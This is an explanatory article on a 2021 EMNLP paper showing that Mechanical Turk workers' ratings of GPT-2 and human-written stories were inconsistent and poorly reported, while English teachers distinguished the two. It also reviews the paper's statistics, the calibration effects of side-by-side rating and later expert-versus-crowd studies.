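# "The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation" (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021)

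## Why researchers bought ratings, and what 45 papers left unreported

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* is a 2021 paper on how researchers measure the quality of machine-written stories. Marzena Karpinska, Nader Akoury and Mohit Iyyer of the University of Massachusetts Amherst presented it at EMNLP, one of the main conferences on natural language processing. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, to rate short stories written by people and by GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. When each worker saw only one kind of story, the two kinds received similar average scores, while English teachers rated the human stories clearly higher on everything except grammar. Workers also gave GPT-2's stories lower scores when they saw each one alongside the human story for the same prompt.

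### Why a story needs a human judge

Open-ended text generation covers tasks with very many acceptable outputs, such as writing a story, a poem or a pun. For more constrained tasks, a program can score the output by comparing it with a reference, a text that a person has written for the same input. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures the share of the output's words and short word sequences that also occur in the reference. ROUGE, which comes from summarisation, mostly measures how much of the reference's wording appears in the output. *NLG Evaluation* (2026), a history of evaluation in natural language generation, describes both as effectively standard by 2010, when the wider field expected translation papers to report BLEU scores and summarisation papers to report ROUGE scores.

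Both metrics give higher scores to text that resembles the reference. This is tolerable in translation, where the source sentence determines most of what the output should contain, but a story prompt leaves most of the content open. In one prompt from the collection that the 2021 study used, ten legendary dentists review every toothpaste, and nine of them are hunting the tenth. If the reference opens with a chase through a car park, a story that opens with the tenth dentist on trial may be just as good, but it will share little with the reference beyond common words and some dental vocabulary. Karpinska and colleagues consider such metrics mostly uninformative for open-ended tasks, and note that researchers commonly report them anyway.

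Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, call human assessment the most trusted form of evaluation in the field but list cost and time among its drawbacks. Mechanical Turk reduced both. In the 2021 study, three workers rated each of 200 stories at $0.20 per rating, for a total of $120 in pay for 600 sets of scores. Many evaluations still relied on a handful of people, but *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, describes the growing use of such platforms to collect judgements from large numbers of raters.

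### How a rating task worked

Mechanical Turk opened in 2005, and Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) gives September 30, 2026 as the date of its permanent closure. The site called anyone who posted work, including researchers, a "requester", and each unit of work a HIT, or human intelligence task. In the 2021 study, each HIT showed a prompt with one or two stories and asked for scores. Workers picked HITs from the marketplace and submitted their answers. The requester had 30 days to approve or reject each answer before Amazon approved it automatically, and a worker whose answer was rejected could lose the fee. Krista Pawloski, who began working on the site in 2008, writes in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* that requesters could refuse payment with no repercussions.

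A requester could send the same HIT to several workers. Each worker could answer it only once, according to a passage of Amazon's guide that a user posted in the forum thread *Multiple assignments*, so three answers had to come from three worker accounts. The three people could change from one story to the next. A study's average score therefore reflected the rating habits of many people, some of whom had seen one story and others dozens.

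By default, every active worker could take every HIT. Amazon's guide for requesters, *Selecting eligible workers*, describes the filters, called qualifications, that limit who can take a HIT. A requester could require a minimum number of approved HITs, a minimum approval rate or a particular location, pay extra for "Masters" (workers with a long record of good performance), or set up a custom qualification such as a test.

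The ready-made filters were weaker than they looked. A worker's approval rate was the percentage of submissions that requesters had approved, but anyone with fewer than 100 submissions automatically had a rate of 100%, according to Amazon's *QualificationRequirement*. Amazon advised requesters who wanted to exclude newcomers to also require more than 100 approved HITs. Requesters rejected very little work, and Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of workers had an approval rate of 98% or above. If that is right, a threshold of 90% or 95% excluded at most 5% of workers. Workers reported their own location when they opened an account.

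### Scores, averages and agreement

Raters usually answered the question in a HIT on a Likert scale, a numbered rating scale. In the 2021 study, raters gave each story separate scores from 1 ("lowest") to 5 ("highest") for grammar, coherence, likability and relevance to the prompt. Researchers typically average such scores over all the stories and raters and compare the means.

The mean rating can stay the same even when raters disagree about every story. Suppose one rater scores four stories, and a second rater scores the same four in one of three ways.

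| | Story 1 | Story 2 | Story 3 | Story 4 | Mean | Alpha with first rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | |
| Second rater, case A | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Second rater, case B | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.125 |
| Second rater, case C | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | −0.75 |

The mean is 3 every time. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement that the 2021 study used. Its general form is

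α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement that the raters actually showed and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance would produce. In the version for scales with equal steps, Dₒ is the average squared difference between two scores for the same story. Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the whole pool, whichever stories they belong to. In case B the two raters differ by 3, 1, 1 and 3 points, so the squared differences are 9, 1, 1 and 9 and Dₒ is 5. For the pool of eight scores Dₑ is about 5.71, and alpha comes to 1 − 5/5.71, or 0.125. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and a negative value, as in case C, is worse than chance.

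When text is well written, nearly every score may be a 4 or a 5. The scores then vary little, so Dₑ is small and a few one-point differences are enough to pull alpha down to around 0. A low alpha can therefore come from careless raters, real differences of taste, or stories that are all about equally good. The 2021 study also reports the percentage of stories on which all three raters chose the same score.

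### What the 45 papers did

Before running their own experiments, Karpinska and colleagues surveyed 45 papers from the 2018 to 2020 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences in natural language processing. They included papers that used Mechanical Turk to evaluate English output from open-ended generation models. The output consisted of stories, metaphors, paraphrases, puns, sarcasm and sentences rewritten in a different style. They excluded machine translation and summarisation, where evaluation is better established.

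Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer do not describe how they searched for papers, so it is unclear whether the 45 are all the papers that qualified or a selection. The category is also fairly loose, and includes papers on sentence simplification, email subject lines, chess commentary and completing knowledge bases. Iyyer co-wrote two of the 45. The counts are best read as describing common practice at these conferences, and small differences between them should carry little weight.

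Some design choices were common across the 45 papers. Twenty-four used a 5-point Likert scale, and 19 of those labelled only the two ends, so each worker had to decide what a 2 or a 4 meant. Twenty-three papers had workers rank two or more outputs. Sixteen papers collected three ratings per item and 13 collected five, with a range of 2 to 11. The most common sample size was 100 items (14 papers), and sizes ranged from 12 to 1,000. Workers most often judged fluency or grammaticality (19 papers), followed by overall quality (12), relevance (10) and coherence (9). Four papers ran several evaluations with different settings, so they appear in more than one category.

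Most of these tasks also involved less text than rating a story does. Twenty-eight of the evaluations covered single sentences, seven covered short paragraphs, and 14 covered longer paragraphs, mostly from story generation. Yet researchers used much the same template for all of them.

### What they left out

Thirty-two of the 45 papers do not report worker qualifications. Anyone repeating one of these studies cannot tell whether the researchers left the task open to everyone, the default, or applied a filter without reporting it. The two choices could recruit quite different people. Where papers do report qualifications, these are usually an approval rate of between 90% and 99% and a minimum of 500 to 5,000 approved HITs.

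*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019), which is not among the 45, reports that workers needed an approval rate above 95%, more than 50 approved HITs and a location in the US, and that they were paid $1 for 25 items. A reader who knows Amazon's rule about the first 100 submissions can work out that workers with 51 to 99 submissions passed the approval filter automatically. Most of the surveyed papers report too little for a reader to detect this weakness.

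Only 11 of the 45 papers mention restricting workers to English-speaking countries or checking their English, although all 45 evaluated English text. Six of the 11 required residence in an English-speaking country, four required native speakers, and one relied on workers' self-reports. If a study had such a restriction and a replication did not, their scores could differ because of the workers rather than the systems. Karpinska and colleagues went on to test the effect of workers' location directly.

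Thirty-five of the 45 papers don't report pay. Pay influences who takes a task and how long they can spend on it, so a repeat at a different rate may not reach the same workers or get the same care. Of the other ten papers, eight give a price per HIT, from $0.05 to $2, and two give an hourly rate of $12 to $20. A price per HIT is hard to interpret without knowing how long the work takes. At $0.05, a worker has to finish a HIT every 15 seconds to earn $12 an hour, which is possible when rating one sentence but not when carefully reading a paragraph-length story and answering four questions about it.

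Fourteen papers do not state how many workers rated each item, so readers cannot judge how precise the average ratings are. Suppose that independent scores for a story have a standard deviation of one point. The mean of three scores then has a standard error of 0.58, and the mean of eleven has one of 0.30. The same gap between two stories could be noise with three raters and a real difference with eleven. The number of items is missing from six papers according to the main text and from five according to the appendix table. It matters for similar reasons, because a few odd examples can shift an average over 12 stories much more than an average over 1,000.

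Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer also list task descriptions and agreement between raters among the details that often go unreported, but they give no count for either. Without an agreement figure, a reader has only the mean, which is the same in cases A, B and C above.

### The earlier reviews

Reviews of other parts of the field had already found similar gaps. Howcroft and colleagues started with all 578 papers from INLG and ENLG, the specialist meetings on language generation, between 2000 and 2019, and documented each step in narrowing these to 165 papers with a human evaluation. Those papers contained 478 evaluations of single criteria. They gave no definition of the criterion for 279 of these evaluations, and no question or prompt for the raters for 311. The papers used 204 different names for what Howcroft and colleagues judged to be 71 distinct criteria, and "fluency" alone corresponded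 to 15 different criteria or combinations of criteria. A second team could therefore copy a study's pay, filters and number of raters on Mechanical Turk and still measure something else under the same name.

The reviewers also had trouble agreeing with each other. In a test on ten papers, agreement on which criterion a paper had really measured reached an alpha of only 0.25, even among the five reviewers who agreed most with the rest.

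van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019), in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, had likewise found little agreement on how to evaluate such systems. The later journal version, *Human evaluation of automatically generated text* (2021), links its recommendations to the stages of planning, running and releasing a study. A parallel survey, *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (2021), found that 5-point scales were typical in creative text generation and that most papers did not reveal the questions they had put to raters.

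Karpinska and colleagues surveyed a narrower set of papers, only those that used Mechanical Turk to evaluate open-ended text, and modeled their own experiments on the most common design they found. Their survey form also recorded whether workers rated human-written text as well as machine output. They don't report how many studies did this, only that most had workers rate machine output by itself, which is the design their experiments tested.

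## What Mechanical Turk workers' ratings showed

Karpinska and colleagues kept the usual 5-point scale and three workers per item, but had workers rate both human-written stories and GPT-2's. They expected the human stories to score well on everything except perhaps likability, which is largely a matter of taste. The human scores could then serve as a rough upper bound, and a rating design would be suspect if GPT-2's stories scored as high.

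### The stories and the questions

The prompts and human stories came from WritingPrompts, a collection of 303,358 stories by users of a Reddit forum of the same name. The researchers drew 200 prompts at random from the collection's test set, the part held back from training. They cut each human story to at most 150 words, ending at the end of a sentence. Workers therefore judged only the openings of stories, so the scores don't measure plot or endings.

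For the machine stories, the researchers fine-tuned the medium-sized version of GPT-2, training it further on stories from WritingPrompts. This version has 355 million parameters, according to *STORIUM*, an earlier study of story generation (Akoury, Wang and colleagues, 2020). The model wrote three stories for each of the 200 prompts, using nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9. At each step, it picked the next token (a word or piece of a word) at random from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities added up to at least 0.9. The researchers cut these stories to 150 words as well, so the average lengths were nearly the same, at 134.5 tokens for the human stories and 137.4 for GPT-2's. They do not explain how they chose among the three stories for each prompt.

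Workers rated each story for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and enjoyability. A HIT paid $0.20 for one story and $0.35 for two. The experiments cost about $1,500 in total.

Every experiment started on a weekday between 11:00 and 11:30 a.m. Pacific time. No worker could take part in more than one experiment, which prevented anyone from rating the same story twice. It also meant that each experiment had different workers, so a difference between two experiments may come from the workers rather than the conditions.

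### Human stories under different filters

The first runs used only the human stories. The table gives the mean score for each attribute, with Krippendorff's alpha in brackets.

| Workers who could take part | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 4.05 (0.08) | 3.92 (0.02) | 3.66 (0.13) | 3.64 (0.02) |
| Approval rate above 90% | 4.16 (0.07) | 4.07 (0.06) | 3.67 (0.07) | 3.68 (0.08) |
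| Also at least 1,000 approved HITs | 3.91 (0.05) | 3.85 (0.08) | 3.60 (0.18) | 3.63 (0.07) |
| Also in an English-speaking country, Day 1 | 4.00 (0.21) | 4.11 (0.14) | 3.71 (0.27) | 3.37 (0.11) |
| Same filters, Day 2 | 3.86 (−0.03) | 3.92 (−0.03) | 3.71 (0.02) | 3.73 (−0.04) |
| Same filters, Day 3 | 3.98 (0.18) | 4.05 (0.13) | 3.46 (0.26) | 3.42 (0.07) |
| Same approval filters, other countries | 3.82 (0.03) | 3.45 (−0.01) | 3.25 (0.03) | 3.32 (−0.09) |

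The filters barely changed the average ratings. On Day 1, coherence and relevance were each only 0.04 higher with all the filters than with the approval rate filter alone. Karpinska and colleagues interpret this as a positive effect on worker quality, because the full set of filters gave the highest scores for these two attributes. But they also conclude that qualifications other than country made no notable difference, which fits the numbers better. When they repeated the run with all the filters, average coherence was as low as 3.92 and relevance as low as 3.46. A high average is also weak evidence of good raters, since a worker who clicks 4 or 5 on everything would produce one too.

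Agreement rose more visibly on Day 1, but it stayed low. All three workers gave the same coherence score to 4.5% of the stories when anyone could take part, and to 16.5% with all the filters. Three people picking from the five scores at random would match on 4% of stories.

### The same task on three days

Because agreement was low, the researchers ran the fully filtered task on two more days. Day 3 resembled Day 1 on everything except relevance. On Day 2, agreement was close to chance level for all four attributes. Grammar and coherence scores were lower on Day 2 than on the other days, but relevance was the same as on Day 1, and likability was the highest of the three days. The paper nevertheless describes all of Day 2's scores as lower.

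The appendix compares each pair of runs, correcting for multiple comparisons. Judging by the mean ratings, the results for coherence and relevance seem to have been swapped. In the coherence table, Day 3 differs significantly from Days 1 and 2, which do not differ from each other. That pattern fits the means for relevance (3.71, 3.71 and 3.46) but not those for coherence (4.11, 3.92 and 4.05), and the relevance table fits the coherence means. If so, coherence differed significantly between Days 1 and 2, and relevance differed between Day 3 and each of the other days. Likability on Day 2 differed significantly from both other days, and grammar did not differ significantly between any two.

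The day itself probably explains little of the variation, since all three runs started on weekdays at the same time. But the workers differed between runs, and while most rated only one or two stories, a very few rated more than half. If one worker supplied 60 of the 600 scores for an attribute and rated a full point higher than everyone else, that worker alone would raise the mean by 0.1.

### Workers in other countries

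Another run kept the approval filters but excluded workers in seven countries where English is a main language: the US, Canada, the UK, Australia, New Zealand, Ireland and Singapore. The remaining workers gave the human stories significantly lower scores for coherence and relevance than workers did on any of the three days. Their grammar scores were lower than those from Days 1 and 3 but not significantly lower than those from Day 2. The drop in coherence, to 3.45, was the largest effect in any run on human stories.

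Karpinska and colleagues suspect weaker English, the most obvious explanation, but they did not test anyone's English, and hurried work could also produce an alpha near zero. Workers can also bypass the filter for English-speaking countries. The paper cites evidence that many use virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, to reach tasks reserved for people in the US.

### How long workers really spent

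The working time that Mechanical Turk reported for each HIT could be far too high, because workers could accept several HITs at once and complete them one after another. If a worker accepts ten HITs together and spends 20 seconds on each, the reported times rise from 20 seconds for the first to 200 for the last, with an average of 110. The time between consecutive submissions is the true 20 seconds.

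Karpinska and colleagues used these gaps to estimate the real times. One worker's reported mean was 360 seconds, but the estimated mean was 22 seconds and the median was 13. Reading a 130-word story in 13 seconds requires a speed of 600 words a minute and leaves no time for the four questions. Akoury and colleagues had already found the same pattern among workers with approval rates of 99%. Mechanical Turk reported an average of ten minutes for their task, but the gaps between submissions suggested that most workers had not read the context they were supposed to judge. Their paper was the only one of the 45 surveyed to report actual working time.

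The researchers then removed every rating by a worker whose median time was below 40 seconds. This removed about 42% of ratings on average, ranging from 20% to 72% across experiments. The paper's introduction gives the 42% as a share of workers, but the section on the experiments shows it is a share of ratings. The two shares can differ considerably because the fast workers often completed the most HITs. Stricter entry requirements barely helped. The time filter still removed 35% of ratings when workers needed an approval rate of at least 99% and at least 10,000 approved HITs.

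On Day 2, the filter raised mean coherence from 3.92 to 4.33 and grammar from 3.86 to 4.04. Relevance and likability changed by less than 0.1. So careless work probably explains part of Day 2's low scores, although the filtered means come from far fewer ratings, too few for the researchers to report agreement.

Gaps between submissions can also mislead. According to Karpinska and colleagues, workers typically accept several HITs, wait for a while and then submit them all in quick succession. The paper gives this as a reason to distrust the mean. But if a worker reads the stories during the wait, the median gap will understate the time spent reading, and the filter will discard careful ratings.

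### GPT-2's stories by themselves

In the central test, with all the filters in place, a new group of workers rated GPT-2's stories without seeing any human ones. Their mean ratings were 3.94 for grammar, 3.82 for coherence, 3.44 for relevance and 3.42 for likability. They spent an average of 91.5 seconds per story, compared with 135.3 seconds for the Day 1 workers who rated human stories, though long pauses between submissions inflate both figures.

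The next table shows how much higher the human stories scored than GPT-2's in each comparison. A negative number means GPT-2 scored higher. Bold marks a statistically significant difference, one that chance would produce less than 5% of the time if there were no real difference.

| Ratings of human stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.06 | **0.29** | **0.27** | −0.05 |
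| Day 2 | −0.08 | 0.10 | **0.27** | **0.31** |
| Day 3 | 0.04 | **0.23** | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Workers in other countries | **−0.12** | **−0.37** | **−0.19** | −0.10 |

The abstract's claim that workers "fail to distinguish" the two kinds of story is stronger than these results support. Nobody asked the workers which stories a machine had written. The human stories had significantly higher average scores on at least one attribute every day, and workers in English-speaking countries never rated GPT-2's stories significantly higher on average. But the attributes on which the human stories led changed with the group of workers. A researcher who used only Day 1's ratings would have concluded that GPT-2 fell short on coherence and relevance, while one who used only Day 3's would have concluded that it fell short on coherence alone. No attribute showed a significant advantage for the human stories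 on all three days.

GPT-2's stories scored higher than the human stories only in the last row, where workers in English-speaking countries rated GPT-2's stories and workers elsewhere rated the human ones. That result reflects the mismatch between the two groups of raters, and is an example of the problems that can arise when papers don't report workers' qualifications.

Even the significant results are less reliable than they look. The tests assume that the 600 ratings in each group are independent, but each story appears three times and some workers appear dozens of times. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) simulated studies in which all the systems were equally good, with 100 documents and three ratings per summary. A test with a 5% threshold should find a difference in 5% of such studies. When the same three people rated everything, standard tests found a difference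 in about 40% of them. With 60 raters who shared the work evenly, the error rate was still about three percentage points too high. Karpinska and colleagues do not report how many workers took part in each run, so the size of the problem in their data is unknown. A mixed-effects model, which estimates how much scores vary between raters and between stories, would have accounted for the repeated workers and stories.

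The non-significant coherence gap of 0.10 on Day 2 is poor evidence that the two kinds of story were equally coherent. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), an analysis of statistical power in language research, found that typical rating studies are too small to reliably detect a difference of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is equivalent to 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

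Inattention may also have hidden some of the difference. If 42% of ratings did not depend on the text, a true gap of one point would shrink to 0.58. The researchers do not report the comparison without the fast workers, which would have tested this directly.

### Both stories in one HIT

In the last run, workers saw a prompt with both the human story and GPT-2's in each task, and rated both stories on all four questions. The gap between their ratings was much clearer than in the earlier runs.

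| | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human stories | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2's stories | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Difference | 0.01 | **0.44** | **0.79** | **0.49** |

The tests here have the same flaw as before, and they also don't account for the same worker scoring both stories in a pair. But these differences are large compared with their standard errors (nearly eleven times the standard error for relevance), so a better analysis is more likely to confirm them than the small gaps between separate runs. The tie on grammar is unsurprising, since GPT-2's output is generally grammatical.

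Karpinska and colleagues attribute the change to calibration, or how a rater decides what each point on the scale means. They hypothesize that workers who read one incoherent machine story after another become more generous than workers who read only coherent human stories. The two groups then use the same scores for different levels of quality, so their averages end up close together. A human story on the same page gives every worker a common point of comparison.

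The means fit this account reasonably well. GPT-2's relevance score was 0.74 lower than when workers saw its stories alone. Relevance scores for the human stories differed by at most 0.25 across the three days, so a stricter group of workers is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The case is weaker for likability, where GPT-2's score fell by 0.43, not much more than the 0.36 difference between Days 1 and 2. The human stories did not gain from the contrast, and their coherence score of 3.83 was lower than on any of the three days. The wider gap therefore came from lower scores for GPT-2.

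Most workers, however, rated only one or two stories, too few to have grown used to bad ones. The hypothesis better fits the few workers who rated dozens and supplied a large share of the scores. Those who rated only one story may have had nothing to compare it with.

Other research supports the idea that scores depend on what a rater has just seen. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator reported that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to give the next ones lower subjectivity scores. This is one person's impression, but it is consistent with the calibration account. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) found that showing crowd raters a number or text as a starting point, called an anchor, significantly shifted their scores for chatbot output. A human story beside GPT-2's could act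 as such an anchor.

Rating stories side by side has other effects that the experiment cannot separate from calibration. Each worker's general strictness applies to both stories, so it largely cancels out when the two ratings are compared, even if no worker's idea of a 3 has changed. People also tend to see two options as more different when judging them together than when judging them separately, so the design may exaggerate the gap between the stories.

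Workers did not agree more about individual stories when they saw both the human and the GPT-2 story. Alpha for coherence was 0.07 for the human stories and 0.04 for GPT-2's, and alpha for likability was −0.04 for GPT-2's. Average ratings could distinguish the two sets of stories, but three workers' scores for a single story were still not a reliable measure of its quality.

*A Confederacy of Models* (2023), a later evaluation of creative writing, used a different method to get scores on a common scale. It gave raters all the stories at once and let them change earlier scores. The raters were also experienced assessors of creative writing, so we cannot attribute their moderate agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance) to the procedure alone.

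## What English teachers' ratings showed, and how far the comparison holds

Karpinska and colleagues gave three English teachers the same task as the workers, with the same interface and questions. The teachers regularly assess student writing and are used to spotting grammatical mistakes and breaks in logic. They came from the researchers' personal networks, and each had a degree in teaching English as a second language or a CELTA, a certificate for teaching English to speakers of other languages. For $125 each, they rated the 200 human stories and then, a week later, GPT-2's 200 stories. Nobody told them that a machine had written the second set.

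### The teachers' scores

The table gives the mean scores, with Krippendorff's alpha in brackets. Bold marks a statistically significant difference.

| | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human stories | 4.50 (0.19) | 4.38 (0.14) | 3.82 (0.25) | 3.69 (−0.01) |
| GPT-2's stories | 4.56 (0.00) | 3.73 (0.17) | 2.54 (0.54) | 2.96 (−0.07) |
| Difference | −0.06 | **0.65** | **1.28** | **0.73** |

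The human stories scored clearly higher on everything except grammar. The significance tests treat the 600 ratings in each set as independent, although only three teachers gave them. Steen and Markert's simulations showed how often this assumption leads tests to find differences that don't exist. The gaps in this study are at least nine times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but a repeat with different teachers is better evidence than the tests.

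The researchers repeated the evaluation with three certified English teachers, hired through the freelancing platform Upwork for $175 each. The teachers gave the human stories an average of 4.55 for coherence and GPT-2's stories 3.99. They also rated the human stories significantly higher for relevance and likability, and the two sets about the same for grammar. The paper's two tables of Upwork results give different means for relevance and likability, but the human stories score higher in both. Three other teachers in a later study by Chiang and Lee also preferred the human stories.

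Teachers agreed with each other little more than workers did. For the human stories, the teachers' alphas were 0.14 for coherence and 0.25 for relevance, compared with 0.14 and 0.27 for the Day 1 workers. One reason is that most of the human stories were coherent, so their scores varied little. All three teachers gave the same coherence score to 25% of the human stories, compared with 16.5% for the Day 1 workers.

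Agreement fell for GPT-2's stories only on grammar and likability, although the paper's introduction reports a drop in agreement for these stories. Alpha rose slightly for coherence and more than doubled for relevance, to 0.54, the highest value in the study. The relevance scores for GPT-2's stories were also the most spread out, which gave the teachers large differences to agree on. The paper also describes agreement among the Upwork teachers as higher than among the first three. Their alpha was higher in five of the eight comparisons but lower for coherence in both sets of stories.

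### Interviews and disputed stories

The teachers' average time per story rose from 69.8 seconds for the human stories to 87.3 seconds for GPT-2's. In interviews of about ten minutes after each set, all three said that GPT-2's stories were harder to rate. Coherence was easy to judge in the human stories but was the hardest attribute to judge in GPT-2's, because the teachers assumed that a person had written the text and tried to work out what the author meant by the stranger passages. Relevance was the easiest to judge, since many of GPT-2's stories strayed from the prompt very quickly.

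All three teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale and had to adjust it for the second set. Even 20 stories was only a tenth of the first set, whereas most workers rated only one or two stories in total. The teachers also thought the task would have been easier if they had seen human stories next to GPT-2's, and they asked for a standard rubric. These comments support the calibration account, though not very strongly. The interviewers asked directly whether the teachers had recalibrated and whether they would have preferred to see both sets at once, so the questions may have suggested the answers.

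Two of the teachers then discussed 60 stories on which they had disagreed most, ten human and ten GPT-2 stories for each of grammar, coherence and relevance. They met over Zoom in two sessions of about two hours, led by one of the researchers. They first rated the stories again without seeing their old scores, and in about 20% of cases the disagreement disappeared. Karpinska and colleagues attribute this to honest lapses in the first round. Some of this change would be expected anyway, because the most extreme disagreements in any set of noisy ratings tend to shrink when people rate again.

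The teachers reached a consensus through discussion in about 80% of cases. Some disputes arose because only one teacher knew a reference. Others concerned slang, which one teacher marked down as ungrammatical and the other accepted because it suited the prompt. The disagreements that remained came from differences in strictness. Discussion can therefore uncover misreadings that averaging their scores would hide. However, the teachers also have a reason to give way to each other, so a consensus does not prove that the final score is right.

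### Where teachers and workers differed

The paper's text contains an error in its comparison of the two groups. It compares the teachers' scores for GPT-2's stories with workers' scores of 4.11 for coherence, 3.71 for relevance and 3.37 for likability, but those are the Day 1 workers' scores for the human stories. When workers rated GPT-2's stories separately from the human ones, they gave them 3.82, 3.44 and 3.42.

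Teachers and workers gave GPT-2's stories similar average scores for coherence (3.73 and 3.82). The teachers' gap between human and GPT-2 stories was wider mainly because they rated the human stories higher, at 4.38, while the workers' daily averages ranged from 3.92 to 4.11. On relevance, the difference came mainly from GPT-2's stories, which the teachers scored 0.90 lower than the workers did. They scored the human stories only 0.11 higher than the Day 1 workers did. So the teachers were not simply stricter or more generous than the workers.

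### Expertise or design?

The abstract contrasts workers with teachers, who could tell human stories from GPT-2's even when they rated the two sets separately. But the teachers worked under different conditions. The same three teachers rated both sets, so each one's habits affected both averages, and all of them had read 200 human stories before they saw any of GPT-2's. The workers who rated GPT-2's stories had rated no human ones for the study. Karpinska and colleagues point out this difference, but the abstract's comparison doesn't account for it.

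The run in which workers saw both stories in one HIT is a fairer comparison. The table shows how much higher the human stories scored in each case.

| Raters | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups of workers, over three days | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.27 | −0.05 to 0.31 |
| Workers who saw both stories together | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Teachers | 0.65 | 1.28 | 0.73 |

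When workers saw both stories together, the gaps between their ratings of the two were about two thirds as large as the teachers' (68% for coherence, 62% for relevance and 67% for likability). The Upwork teachers' gap for coherence was 0.56, and the workers' gap was almost four fifths of that. Most of the apparent difference between teachers and workers therefore disappears when both groups have seen both kinds of story.

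Inattention could account for the rest. If a third of the workers' ratings were unrelated to the text, gaps as large as the teachers' would shrink to about the size of the workers' gaps for coherence and likability. For relevance, the share would have to be 38%. The time filter removed slightly more than that on average, although not all of the removed ratings were careless and the paper gives no separate figure for the side-by-side run. Practice could also explain some of the difference, since each teacher rated 400 stories. The teachers may also have felt more obliged to do the work well, because they knew one of the researchers personally or had been hired by name. Training in judging text may matter too, but the study can't show how much.

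Another problem is that the teachers always rated the human stories first, which may have made the generated stories look worse by contrast. The repeat with Upwork teachers used the same order, so it has the same weakness. However, the teachers' grammar scores stayed level, so they did not become stricter about everything.

*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026), which Karpinska also co-wrote, balanced the order in which readers saw human and AI translations. Fifteen avid readers compared published human translations of novels with AI translations in excerpts of about 8,000 words. Each reader covered two books, starting with the human version of one and the AI version of the other, and the two readers of each book took opposite orders. They rated the first version before seeing the second. After a day's break, they compared the two versions side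 by side in passages of about 300 words.

A version of this design with both teachers and workers could separate the explanations for the 2021 results. Each person's first set of ratings would show how the groups judge one kind of story in isolation, and the second would show how their judgments change after they have seen both kinds. Workers would have to rate as many stories as the teachers and meet the same minimum reading time. If the groups' ratings still differed, expertise would be the most likely reason.

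### Experts and general readers on newer models

GPT-2's stories had faults that any careful reader could notice. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested whether expert and general readers still differ when the machine's text is much better. The experts were 28 writers, nearly all from leading Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing in the US. The general readers were 516 people with college degrees, recruited through Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform for research.

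The MFA writers and the AI models received the same assignment, to write an excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors. They worked from 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed description of the excerpt's content. In one condition, the researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024, only this prompt. In the other, they fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They also had GPT-4o correct errors and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned excerpts, so some of their quality may come from this editing.

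Readers saw a human and an AI excerpt together, unlabelled and in random positions, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style. The table shows odds ratios, where a value above 1 means readers favoured the AI text and a value below 1 means they favoured the human text.

| Readers | Prompted AI, quality | Prompted AI, style | Fine-tuned AI, quality | Fine-tuned AI, style |
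|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA readers | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.87 | 8.16 |
| General readers | 1.82 | 1.06 | 5.42 | 16.65 |

These ratios make the preferences look more lopsided than they were. Each is the odds of choosing the AI excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one, which in a choice between two texts is the square of the ordinary odds. On quality, a ratio of 1.87 means that MFA readers chose the fine-tuned AI text 58% of the time, and 5.42 means that general readers chose it 70% of the time. By the same calculation, MFA readers chose the prompted AI text about 27% of the time and general readers about 57%. A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports that experts preferred human writing to prompted AI text in 82.7% of cases, compared with the 73% implied here. Counting each pair once, by the majority of its judges, might explain the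 difference.

The two groups disagreed about which prompted text was better, but after fine-tuning they disagreed only about how much better the AI text was. Calibration can't explain this, because everyone judged both excerpts at the same time. Rushing alone doesn't explain the general readers' ratings either, since the researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison and required everyone to justify their choices in writing.

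The groups still differed in more than training. The MFA readers had written the human excerpts, and although they never judged their own, they may have favoured the kind of writing they and their colleagues produce. They also earned $75 for ten quality comparisons, while the general readers earned about $15 an hour. Agreement on the quality of prompted text was moderate among MFA readers, with a kappa of 0.41, and close to chance among general readers, at 0.08. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected general readers to agree less and attribute this to their more varied tastes, which is plausible, but weak attention to subtle differences would also produce low agreement.

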